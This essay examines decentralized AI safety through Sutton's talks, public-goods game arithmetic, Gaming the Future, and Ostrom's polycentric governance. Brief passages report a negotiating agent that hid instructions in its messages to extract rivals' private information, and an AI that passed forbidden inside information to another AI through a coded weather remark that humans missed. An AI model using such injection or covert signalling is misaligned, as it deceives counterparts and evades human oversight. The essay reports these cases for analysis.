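# Polycentric governance, defensive technology and narrow AI services as support for decentralized AI safety

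## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Decentralized AI safety is a family of proposals for keeping artificial intelligence safe without putting it under a single controller. The proposals assume a world of many AI systems with different makers, owners and tasks. One way to keep such systems from doing harm is central control, in which one authority, or a few acting together, decides what AI anyone may build, what goals it has or how much computing power it gets. The other is to rely on AI systems dealing with one another and with people on terms that give anyone more to lose than to gain by harming others. The dispute is over how much safety the second approach can provide.

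Its most prominent advocate among AI researchers is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports on a keynote that May in which he argued for "decentralized cooperation", where people or machines pursue different goals and deal with one another for mutual benefit.

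Three older proposals bear on whether that could work. Polycentric governance, the subject of political scientist Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), leaves rule-making to many centres of decision that are formally independent, overlap, and take account of one another under shared rules. Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a plan to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack and give central authorities no extra power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, restated it in *d/acc* (2025). Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which general capability comes from many AI services with bounded tasks, and agents are one class of product among them. Ostrom studied water supply, policing and forests, not AI, and neither Buterin nor Drexler was defending Sutton's keynote,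 which came later.

Critics raise two objections to decentralized cooperation. The first is that many independent agents may fail to coordinate, even when all would gain by it. The second is that cooperation may break down when some parties are far stronger than others, because the strong no longer need the consent of the weak. Sutton partly concedes the first objection. According to BetaKit, he told his audience that humans often "suck" at cooperation.

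### Coordination failure in one game

In a coordination failure, each party acts sensibly for itself, but all end up worse off than they could have been. Economists study it with the public-goods game. Four players hold 10 tokens each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to keep the tokens or put them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. A contributed token therefore becomes 1.6 tokens, or 0.4 for each player.

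If all four players contribute, the pot holds 40 tokens, grows to 64, and each player ends with 16. If nobody contributes, each ends with the original 10. If one player keeps her tokens while the other three contribute, the pot holds 30, grows to 48 and pays 12 to each player. The contributors end with 12, while the defector ends with 22 because she also kept her original 10.

The same arithmetic covers every case a player can face:

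| Other players who contribute | Tokens after contributing | Tokens after keeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
| One | 8 | 14 |
| Two | 12 | 18 |
| Three | 16 | 22 |

In every row, a player who keeps all ten tokens ends up with 6 more than one who contributes them. Each token put in the pot costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, so contributing all ten loses 6 whatever the others do. Game theorists call keeping the tokens a dominant strategy because it is the best choice regardless of what the other players choose. When all four players keep their tokens, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their choice alone. Each then has 10 tokens, but would have had 16 if everyone had contributed. A lone defector gains 6 tokens compared with full cooperation, while the other three players lose 4 each, or 12 in total.

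The dilemma does not depend on these exact numbers. It exists whenever *a* < 1 < *na*, where *n* is the number of players and *a* is what each player gets back per contributed token. A contributed token then returns less than one token to its owner but more than one to the group. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) also used four players and a return of 0.4, with 20 tokens each. Researchers now run the game with language models as players. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten AI agents start with 10 tokens each and the multiplier is 3, which gives a return of 0.3.

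People contribute more than the theory predicts at first, but come close to its prediction by the end. Human players typically put in 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens in the early rounds, and less as the game goes on, according to the summary of earlier experiments in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026). When Fehr and Gächter gave players no means of punishing one another, between 53 and 75 per cent of them contributed nothing in the tenth and last round, and the rest contributed little.

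### What can change the result

Repetition is the simplest remedy. Suppose the four players play the game repeatedly, and each contributes as long as everyone has contributed so far but keeps everything from then on if anyone defects. A defector gains 6 tokens once and loses 6 in every later round, since she gets 10 instead of 16. If each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, and a player who cares only about tokens has no reason to defect.

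That result is fragile in two ways. First, if everyone knows which round is the last, selfish players have no reason to contribute in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter announced the number of rounds to remove any material motive for cooperating. Second, repetition makes cooperation possible for selfish players but not certain, because universal defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If all four players expect the others to contribute nothing, they will keep contributing nothing themselves.

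Reputation extends the remedy to strangers. A player who will never meet the same three people again can still lose by defecting if her next partners can look up what she did and turn her away. To do so, they must be able to identify her as the one who defected. Fehr and Gächter deliberately prevented such identification in one version of their experiment. The group stayed together, but the software shuffled the order in which the other three players' contributions appeared on each screen, so nobody could tell whether a low contributor in one round had also contributed little in the round before.

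The third remedy is enforcement. In the game above, a fine of more than 6 tokens for keeping everything would make contribution the better choice in every row of the table. But somebody has to notice the defection and impose the fine, which may be costly. A central authority can do this, and so can the players themselves. Fehr and Gächter found that many players were willing to pay to do it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction between decentralized, informal institutions, such as norms, and centralized, formal ones, such as legal systems.

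Even if engineers gave every AI system good goals to begin with, the systems could still produce a bad result as a group. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2023) describes a game between two AI agents whose goals are both very close to what their designers want, but very slightly different from each other. Some outcomes of the game are good for everybody. However, its only equilibrium is the worst outcome in the game, and two ordinary learning programs that each try to maximize their own score will end up there. This is a constructed case, and it leaves open how often real systems would meet such a game.

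### Public goods and common-pool resources

The pot in the game is a public good, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting and one person's benefit takes nothing from another's. A weather forecast is a public good, and so would be a published method for making AI systems safer, since a second laboratory could use it without leaving less for the first. Fehr and Gächter give the everyday example of a queue. Everybody gains from an orderly line, but each person would gain a little more by pushing in.

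A common-pool resource is also hard to fence off, but each person who draws on it leaves less for the others. Once one boat lands a fish, no other boat can catch it. The same is true of water pumped from a shared underground basin.

Although the incentives are similar, people supply too little of a public good and take too much from a common-pool resource. A remedy for one may therefore not suit the other. A fishing village can count catches and set quotas, whereas a group short of contributions has to get people to contribute when they would rather leave it to others. Much of Ostrom's best-known evidence comes from common-pool resources, so anyone who applies her conclusions to AI has to ask which kind of problem they are dealing with.

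### Unequal power and the outside option

The four players in the game start with the same tokens and can do each other the same amount of harm. In many real dealings, the parties have unequal resources or unequal power to harm each other.

A dairy farmer sells to the only buyer in the district, a supermarket chain that collects from two hundred farms. The chain would pay up to 50 cents a litre if it had to. If the two cannot agree on a price, the chain fills its shelves from the other farms and the farmer pours the milk away. A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses to deal or leaves an arrangement. The chain's outside option is nearly as good as a deal, while the farmer's is worth nothing for milk already in the tank, so the farmer may have to accept 20 cents. If a cheese maker then opens nearby and offers 35 cents, the chain must pay at least that much, because the farmer's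 outside option has improved.

Power is unequal when one party can take from, ignore or replace another without losing much. The chain can replace the farmer, but courts and police stop it from simply taking the milk. This limit matters because a weaker party that can refuse will accept only deals that leave it better off than refusing, however lopsided they are. Once the stronger party can take what it wants, the weaker one loses even that protection.

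The second objection is more than a harder version of the first. Repetition, reputation and enforcement all work by threatening a defector with some loss. The others may stop contributing, refuse to deal with the defector, or impose a fine. A party that doesn't need the others' contributions and can't be made to pay a fine has little to fear from these threats.

### LLM agents, and why they now meet

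A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools and memory, which let it act over many steps. In *Project Vend*, for example, the AI company Anthropic had one of its Claude models spend a long period running a small shop in its office, made up of a refrigerator and some baskets. The model could search the web for products to stock and, within the experiment, message a wholesaler and the people who refilled the shelves.

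An agent that buys and sells will eventually deal with somebody else's agent. Simpler programs have been doing so for years, sometimes by accident. Conitzer describes two Amazon booksellers whose software automatically priced the same book about the biology of flies. One program kept its price just below the rival's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the rival's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised the price by roughly a quarter with every round of updates, until it reached about $24 million.

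Besides applying a formula, LLM agents can haggle. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that by July 2026 companies were using them to negotiate supplier contracts. The fullest public account of agents bargaining on both sides is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each an agent with a $100 budget, and let the agents trade for a week with no human approving any deal. The agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then handed over the goods.

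Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which each person's agent was randomly assigned either the company's strongest model at the time or its smallest. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when the stronger model was selling it, and the median price in the marketplace was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals as just as fair. This is a mild form of inequality, since every agent could refuse any offer and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered. The outside option of selling to someone else also affected prices. A stronger agent asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid against one another, while a weaker agent asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained.

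Outside a company's own office, agents will have different makers as well as different owners, and some will cheat. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes an analysis by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School of more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information. Clubic also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic is drafting norms for how its agents should negotiate, including how far they should distrust the other agent and when they should check with the person they represent. No law yet covers agents that trade on someone's behalf, so for now the companies that build them are writing the rules.

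## The case for safety through cooperation among many agents

Sutton argues for decentralized cooperation in short passages of talks and interviews that are mainly about how machines learn. He presented part of the argument in Toronto in 2023, returned to it in Edmonton, Singapore and Shanghai in 2025, and made it one of the three points of a talk at UCLA in February 2026. In the abstract of that talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both cases we should avoid centralized control that comes from fear.

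### From the economy to AI

The argument begins with trade. According to the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin (2025), Sutton said that an economy works best when people have different goals and abilities. If one neighbour wants a bicycle and the other would rather have the money, a sale leaves both better off, whereas if both want the bicycle, one has to go without. Sutton extends this to agents of any kind, which he thinks can benefit each other without sharing a goal. In *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), the Shanghai government's English account of the same speech, he presents decentralized cooperation as a sturdier alternative to a common purpose.

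This puts Sutton at odds with much work on AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems the goals people want them to have. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton asked his Toronto audience who had the authority to choose those goals, and thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are best. Since people with different goals mostly manage to live together, he saw no need for AI systems to have exactly the same goals as humans. He suggested that an AI system might, in some contexts, be more like a citizen than a tool.

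He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. A self-driving car shares the road with people who never agreed to deal with it, and it can kill one of them before anyone can refuse. Plenty of other software also affects bystanders, so the exception is broader than it looks. Rifat reports no rule for deciding which systems should be citizens and which should stay tools.

Sutton objects that central control spoils cooperation, which he calls the source of everything good in the world. In a June 2025 lecture in Singapore, covered in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control. He feared that a central authority would take too much power and turn authoritarian, or bring "sclerotic friction" into people's lives. He also thought that such calls could turn parties that are well able to coexist against each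 other.

Human governments have done both of these things often enough. But the argument also depends on control doing more harm than going without it, and people who want to pause or limit AI weigh the same harms and reach the opposite conclusion. Sutton mostly answers them by playing down the danger. He told BetaKit that AI "doomers" were out of line and their concerns overblown, and in Shanghai he said that certain organizations and people stoke the fear because they benefit from it. Some of them may well benefit, but that doesn't settle whether the fear is justified.

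At Upper Bound, a conference in Edmonton, Sutton compared demands to control AI with demands to control people and found the arguments for the two "eerily similar". For people, BetaKit lists controls on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. For AI, it lists open letters asking for a pause, limits on computing power, and attempts to align AI systems with people's goals. Sutton's politics probably help explain why the comparison comes naturally to him, since Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific advisor, describes him in its profile as a libertarian.

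Only some of the measures on the AI list are forms of central control. A legal cap on computing power is one, because a single authority decides for everyone. But a company that trains its own model to follow its customers' wishes decides nothing for other companies, which can train theirs differently. Someone could therefore accept all of Sutton's arguments against central control and still want each developer to align its own systems.

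His objection to alignment itself rests on how people ought to treat AI systems. In Toronto he said that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He gives a more practical reason in *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, an interview on IBM's Japanese site. He argues that AI systems that grow up amid trust and cooperation will learn to live with people, and that people who treat them as adversaries risk building systems with strong reasons to resist.

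### Changing the world that AIs live in

Sutton argued in Singapore that to keep AI systems with their own goals from doing harm, we ought to change the world they live in instead of changing the AIs. NUS News reports him saying that AIs won't cooperate if they grow up where it isn't rational to do so.

This follows from how Sutton expects future AI to learn. In his Upper Bound keynote, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, Sutton (2025) explained that he expects AI systems to move from learning on human data to learning from their own interactions. Reinforcement learning teaches a system whatever behavior its environment rewards. In the four-player token game, a learner rewarded only for its own tokens would come to keep them. With a large enough fine for keeping them, the same program would come to contribute them, with no change to its goal.

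So the safety in Sutton's proposal has to come from institutions that can make and enforce such rules. He accepts at least the general point. According to Xinmin, he said in Shanghai that people don't always achieve cooperation and must seek, support and institutionalize it. He also told an Edmonton audience that humans are often bad at cooperating, so he can hardly expect cooperation to appear unaided. But in these talks, as reported, he doesn't say what the institutions would be, who would judge a dispute between two AI agents, or what penalty would work against a program whose owner can start another copy.

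Sutton does describe a research institute, Openmind, which he co-founded in 2023 and which makes all of its research freely available so that no country can control it. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. His new company, Oak Lab, is for-profit. That month he told reporters in Shanghai that sharing advanced knowledge lowers the risk of misuse, but that some core techniques need patent protection for a while to pay for the research (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

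Open publication makes it harder for one government or company to monopolize what researchers know. But it doesn't give anyone a way to punish an agent that cheats, and that agent's owner can also read the published research.

The comparison with children suggests a second way for cooperation to develop. Sutton told IBM that children learn compassion and fairness from adults who show them, and that AI could learn in the same way. In Shanghai he described a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where Openmind and a partner company want robots to learn by trial and error over months, and where he hopes people will nurture them until they can join human society. Upbringing differs from incentives as a safeguard because it may still work when the incentives fail. A merchant raised to be honest may stay honest after courts stop punishing fraud, when one who only feared punishment would cheat.

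Sutton doesn't put much weight on shared values. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested giving AI systems robust, prosocial values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton didn't object to teaching general principles, but he asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. Without such agreement, cooperation has to depend more on rules.

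Also, Sutton's argument is mainly about later systems with goals of their own, rather than the agents now bargaining over supplier contracts. He told Patel that large language models have no real goals, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world, though he accepted that a system looking for a mathematical proof has a goal of a kind. A language-model agent that buys office supplies is working towards its owner's goal. Evidence from today's agents is therefore only partly relevant to his argument.

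### Succession and who gains power

Alongside the hopeful argument about cooperation, Sutton makes a prediction about who will end up in charge. He gave it to Patel in four steps:

1. No government or organization can impose a single point of view on humanity, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
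4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable. He gave the same four steps in Shanghai.

The lack of consensus is hard to dispute, although states that agree about little else have banned particular weapons. The two predictions about research have no firm dates. In 2025 BetaKit reported that he put the odds of something like artificial general intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. According to 金, he told reporters in July 2026 that the industry's median estimate was 2040, and that this estimate could be ten years too late or twenty too early.

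The conclusion depends most on the claim about power, and Sutton offers the least support for it. Patel agreed with all four steps, so the claim went untested in the interview. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely correlated, and Sutton remarked that most of humanity has no say in who controls the atom bombs. A much wider gap in intelligence might strengthen the link, but he doesn't explain how.

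If he is right about power, his promise of mutual benefit is doubtful. People without augmentation would be like the dairy farmer with only one buyer. They would have a shrinking share of the world's resources and less and less that the stronger party needed. Each deal might still leave them better off than refusing it, but refusing would leave them with less every decade. The argument for decentralized cooperation includes no way to prevent this decline, which we should expect if the succession argument is right.

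Sutton has two partial answers. One is that "the most intelligent" could be a large, mixed group that includes augmented humans, in which case power would still be spread among many. The other is that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, a point Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made in Toronto and Sutton agreed with. Rifat reports that Sutton also said he wants approaches that avoid dominance. But a group can lose its bargaining power long before anyone tries to exterminate it.

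Sutton's larger reply is that people needn't see succession as a loss. He told Patel that the arrival of designed minds is the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and planets with life. He said we can choose whether to call such minds our offspring and be proud of them. Somebody who takes that view may consider the future a success if it goes well for the successors, even if ordinary humans have little power in it, whereas most people who ask whether AI will be safe are asking whether humans will be safe. Sutton admits that succession could turn out badly.

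He also told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the view that power will inevitably pass to AI, because a choice is voluntary only if a person can decline, and nobody could decline to live in that world. People might still have smaller choices, such as whether to accept an implant or work for an AI-run company, but they would need an institution that could protect their right to refuse against parties that keep growing stronger.

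The lack of consensus that Sutton uses as a premise also creates a difficulty for his own proposal. He argues that succession is inevitable partly because nobody can get all of humanity to stop. If so, nobody can get all of humanity to adopt rules that make cooperation rational for AI systems either, so his proposal needs institutions that work without worldwide agreement.

A digital mind with spare computing power could send out copies of itself to study different subjects, then merge what they learned into its own mind. Sutton warned Patel that the imported knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals and take over the mind that absorbed it. The negotiating agent that did well at MIT by hiding instructions in its messages used a crude form of this attack. The risk gives AI systems a reason to remain separate, which suits a proposal that needs many agents. It also makes trade between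 them more dangerous, because knowledge is one of the main things they could offer each other.

### Civilization as the superintelligence

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann develop a similar position in much more detail in their book *Gaming the Future*. Its AI chapter, Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, starts from the idea that civilization is already a superintelligence. No single person could build a passenger jet, but thousands of people and companies can, each knowing a small part of the job and making requests of one another. They consider this superintelligence aligned with human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary dealings, which leave each side better off by its own standards. They also think its lack of an overall goal helps keep it safe.

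They would admit AI systems to this civilization as new players. They want to avoid a singleton, one artificial general intelligence that displaces civilization and dominates the world. A singleton would need the right values, and philosophers have never agreed on what those are.

Even the prospect of a singleton is dangerous. If a nuclear power believes that a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible. This adds to Sutton's warning about abuse, because the danger begins before anyone holds central power, and the rival's good intentions wouldn't remove it. The argument applies less to ordinary regulation, since an office that licenses AI models is far from a singleton.

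The model for these institutions is the United States Constitution, which gave officials as little power as their jobs required and set the institutions against one another. Foresight Institute sums up the result as "Friction is a feature, not a bug", which is nearly the opposite of Sutton's complaint in Singapore. Delay that stops a government from abusing its power also stops it from acting quickly, so people can disagree about whether the delay is a safeguard or a defect. The example also involves a good deal of government, since a constitution restrains the powerful only where courts and officials are willing to enforce it.

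Several of their tools are meant to help agents cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob want to work on a project together, but each fears doing the work and getting nothing back. Alice's agent could be instructed to hand over her half as soon as Bob's arrives, provided it arrives by Friday, and Bob's agent could be instructed to release his half within an hour of receiving hers. If both agents' code is open, Alice and Bob can check these instructions before starting. The Foresight Institute chapter also cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents able to read each other's code might cooperate where theory would normally predict defection. Outside evaluators could similarly test a company's model against agreed standards without seeing its inner workings, though the encryption methods for this still require too much computation for large-scale use.

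The authors acknowledge that transparency between machines can leave people out. They describe an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft and told it not to disclose it, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers saw nothing in the remark, but a second AI worked out the hidden warning. Much human cooperation depends on people being fairly poor liars, and AI systems may not have that limit. The authors also worry that AI agents could use binding commitments to cooperate with one another better than humans can.

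Foresight Institute argues that a far more capable AI would still have reason to trade with people because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Say an AI system can draft 60 contracts or plan 30 home repairs in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or plan two repairs. In the time it takes to plan one repair, the AI system could draft two contracts, but the person could draft only half of one. If she plans two repairs and swaps them for two contracts, she ends the hour with two contracts instead of one. The AI system saves the four minutes it would have spent planning those repairs, drafts four contracts in that time, and keeps two after the trade. Both sides gain however wide the gap in ability is, provided that the stronger party has to trade and cannot take what it wants.

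That proviso depends on size. As long as every player is small compared with the rest of the world, each has an interest in upholding rules that let it draw on everyone else's work, and all come to expect the others to deal voluntarily. The book's authors warn that this expectation can collapse if one player grows until the rest of the world isn't much bigger. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) describes the book as very optimistic about cooperative AI. Sutton's own forecast gives some reason to agree, because if resources flow to the most intelligent, and resources buy more intelligence, the leading player can keep growing. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann hope that an ecosystem of specialists will prove so useful that nobody has much to gain from building a single AI that does everything.

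## Polycentric governance: many overlapping authorities

Sutton's proposal depends on institutions that make cooperation worthwhile, but he doesn't say what they would look like. Elinor Ostrom spent most of her career studying such institutions among people. She wanted to know how farmers who share a canal, or towns that pump from the same underground basin, manage to make and enforce rules for one another without a single authority in charge.

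### From city government to the commons

The idea of polycentric governance began in an argument about American cities. A metropolitan area might contain dozens of towns and special districts with overlapping duties, and reformers in the mid-twentieth century wanted to merge them into one government. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that this apparent chaos might be a working system, which they called polycentric. Studies of California's water suppliers later in the decade supported them. A small town could buy a service from a larger producer and change the contract if it was unhappy, whereas a neighbourhood inside a big city had no say of its own.

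Elinor Ostrom studied a groundwater basin on the California coast where companies and cities were pumping so much water that seawater was seeping in. The pumpers met every month in a private water association and faced each other in court. Eventually they went to the legislature and the voters to get a special district that would replenish the basin.

In her 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom turned to fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will graze it to ruin, and many readers concluded that a government or a private owner had to take over. According to economic theory, the users were unlikely to solve the problem themselves, because everyone in the group benefits from writing rules and watching for cheats, so each user would rather leave that work to somebody else. Yet Ostrom found groups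 that had done both for centuries. Her Nobel lecture, published in 2010, brought together the work on cities and the work on commons.

### What counts as polycentric

Michael McGinnis, a colleague of the Ostroms at Indiana University, gives the most careful definition. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (2016), he describes a system of many centres of authority with overlapping jurisdictions, each with enough autonomy to make decisions for some group. The centres adjust to one another and often make new agreements. This produces a stable social order in which people can handle each task at the scale that suits it.

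Overlapping authorities alone don't make a system polycentric. McGinnis calls a system fragmented if its authorities overlap but can't coordinate at all. He says the same of a federation whose units nest neatly under a single top authority. Under Vincent Ostrom's test, a system is polycentric only if no single office has the final monopoly on legitimate force, as one does in a hierarchy.

A polycentric system differs from anarchy because all its centres share a general set of rules. Vincent Ostrom later admitted that the 1961 article had neglected these rules, and McGinnis notes that Ostrom never specified them in much detail. This is a problem for applying the idea to AI, since it's hard to say who would keep the shared rules in force.

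By this definition, a market is a polycentric system limited to voluntary exchange. The trade between AI systems that Sutton hopes for and *Gaming the Future* advocates would therefore be only part of a polycentric order, which also needs courts, associations, and public bodies that can collect money and impose penalties.

McGinnis counts a system as polycentric only if it delivers good results, and he calls one that has the right structure and process but doesn't deliver them "proto-polycentric". Anyone who uses this definition can't cite good results as evidence that polycentric systems work. The useful evidence is what happens when people set up many overlapping authorities, whether or not it goes well.

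### Eight principles on one canal

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful commons shared, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The long-lasting systems did share more general features, which she called design principles. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) gives Nepal's farmer-run irrigation systems as an example that has most of these features. Most of the farmers own less than a hectare and grow rice, and they build their dams from mud, trees and stones.

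If forty farms share a canal of this kind, those near the intake get water first and those at the tail get whatever is left.

The first principle is clear boundaries. The farmers need to know which forty farms may draw water and which stretch of canal the rules cover. Otherwise a newcomer can dig a side channel, and nobody can be sure that he has no right to the water. The farmers then have little reason to save water that a newcomer will take.

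Second, the rules have to fit local conditions, and what each farmer gets has to be roughly in proportion to what she puts in. Irrigators often divide both water and repair work by land owned, so a farmer with twice the land gets twice the water and owes twice the labour. If the farms at the head took most of the water while everyone did equal work, the farmers at the tail would stop turning up for repairs.

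Third, most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. They know things that an outside planner doesn't, such as which field drains too fast. Ostrom also warns that people who have come to lose more than they gain from the rules, and who can't get their objections heard, may start to cheat, and that others then follow.

The fourth principle is monitoring. Even a farmer who thinks the system is fair will be tempted to open his gate at night in a dry week. Somebody has to check the gates and the state of the canal. That person should be one of the farmers or answer to them, because a guard who answers to nobody on the canal can take bribes or stay at home.

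Under the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, a first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones. A small fine shows everyone that cheating gets noticed, without making an enemy of a neighbour who broke the rules once. In the repeated token game, all the players sustained cooperation by threatening to stop contributing forever after a single defection. Ostrom and her colleagues found no commons where people did this.

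The sixth principle is that disputes should be settled quickly, cheaply and locally. Two farmers can honestly disagree about whether a turn of water ends at sunrise or when the next farmer arrives. If nobody settles it, each will read the rule in his own favour. The most famous court of this kind is in Valencia, Spain, another of Ostrom's cases. It has met outside the cathedral every Thursday at noon for hundreds of years, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Elinor Ostrom did not solve the Tragedy of the Commons*.

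The last two principles concern institutions beyond the canal. The seventh is that outside authorities recognize the users' right to make their own rules. Without this recognition, a farmer who loses a vote can ask a district official to overturn it, and the others learn that their agreements don't hold. Nepal's farmers have long had the authority to form their own water associations.

The eighth principle, nested layers, applies when a resource is part of something larger. If another canal draws from the same river upstream, our forty farms can manage their own canal perfectly and still run out of water. They need a body that covers both canals, and perhaps another for the whole river. In Valencia, thousands of small farmers belong to ten self-governing groups that depend on each other's water. Small groups can settle daily problems face to face and refer only those that affect other groups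 to a larger body.

Ostrom wants the larger authorities in these upper layers to supply accurate information, provide places to resolve conflicts, and back up local monitoring and penalties. This is quite different from believing that small groups do best when governments leave them alone. McGinnis gives an example from American pollution law. Some states cut their environmental standards to attract industry, but national rules set a minimum. Above that minimum, campaigners shamed polluters and some companies competed to look greener.

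### When a group can agree on rules

Many groups never get as far as writing rules. Ostrom sets out the choice as a comparison each user makes. Let *D* be what a user expects to gain each year by replacing the old rules with new ones. Against it stand the cost of negotiating the rules, *C*₁, the short-term cost of changing how she uses the resource, *C*₂, and the long-term cost of monitoring, *C*₃. She will support the change only if

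*D* > *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃.

Suppose a farmer at the tail of the canal expects her harvest to rise from 100 sacks to 130, and puts the three costs at 10, 5 and 10 sacks. She favours the change because her gain of 30 sacks exceeds the total cost of 25. A farmer at the head whose harvest would drop from 140 sacks to 135 opposes it even before counting any costs. The farmers at the tail may win if a majority can decide, but nothing will change if the head farmers have a veto.

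A powerful coalition can also write rules that make everyone else worse off. Ostrom points out that a coalition that has to enforce its own rules has some reason to be fair, because people who benefit from a rule are easier to police. That reason weakens when an outside authority does the enforcing, so outside support can sustain unfair agreements as well as fair ones.

Strong users can help bring about agreement when they depend on the shared resource. A rich farmer who relies on a canal as much as the others may pay most of the cost of organizing, because she has a lot to lose if it fails. Agreement is harder when strong users can go elsewhere. An industrial fishing company can empty one bay and sail to the next, leaving the villagers who fish there with what remains.

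### Evidence from police, canals and forests

In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues tested the case for merging police departments. They compared large and small departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large centralized department did better across their range of measures. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, departments rarely duplicated each other's services for the same residents.

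The same research found that some police work benefited from concentration. Areas with many separate patrol departments were more efficient, and so were areas where only a few producers ran the radio systems and crime laboratories. Local knowledge helps patrol officers, but a laboratory needs enough cases to justify its equipment. The studies therefore support dividing up a service task by task, with some tasks left to a few producers. All the departments also worked under the same state laws and courts, and none could take over its neighbours by force.

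The irrigation evidence is more direct. Wai Fung Lam compared 150 farmer-run and government-run systems in Nepal on their physical condition, how much water reached farmers in different seasons, and how much the land produced. According to Ostrom, the farmer-run systems did significantly better on all three after Lam controlled for terrain and size, although many of the government systems had better engineering. Who governed the system explained more of the difference than any other factor in his analysis. A later dataset of 229 systems gave the same result. The canals were not randomly assigned to farmers or officials, so some of the gap may come from farmers taking on canals that were easier to run.

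The form of ownership mattered less in forests. Tanya Hayes compared 76 government-owned protected forests with 87 others under public, private or communal ownership and found no statistical difference in density. Another study, of 178 groups of forest users, found that forests were denser where users did more monitoring, whether or not the group was formally organized.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás carried out the broadest check on the design principles, reviewing more than 100 studies. About two-thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting systems follow most of the principles and failed ones don't. Ostrom accepted the reviewers' proposal to split three of the principles. For example, the boundary of the user group is now separate from the boundary of the resource.

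Two-thirds is a good result for a theory that covers Swiss pastures and Philippine canals, but published case studies aren't a random sample of commons. Ostrom thought that researchers who found the principles inadequate tended to read them too rigidly. She may be right, but reading a principle more loosely also makes it harder for any case to count against it.

### What talking and fines do

Field studies can't easily separate the effect of one principle from the rest, so Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested agreements alone, penalties alone, and the two together. The experiments used a shared resource instead of a common pot. Eight players each divided their tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and the resource, which paid less per token as the group put more in.

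Eight selfish players would each put 8 tokens into the shared resource, or 64 in total, while the group would earn most by putting in 36. Those totals result if a private token earns 5 and a token in the resource earns 23 − *X*/4, where *X* is the group's total. At 64 tokens, each token in the resource earns 7, which is 2 more than a private token, and at 36 each earns 14. But a player who adds one more token when the total is 36 gains about 7.6, while the other seven lose about 7.9 between them.

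When players couldn't communicate, they put in even more than predicted for selfish players. After ten rounds, some groups could talk face to face. Their promises weren't binding, and they still saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had broken a promise. Even so, they often agreed on a limit and mostly stuck to it. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown offender. Talking repeatedly raised earnings a great deal.

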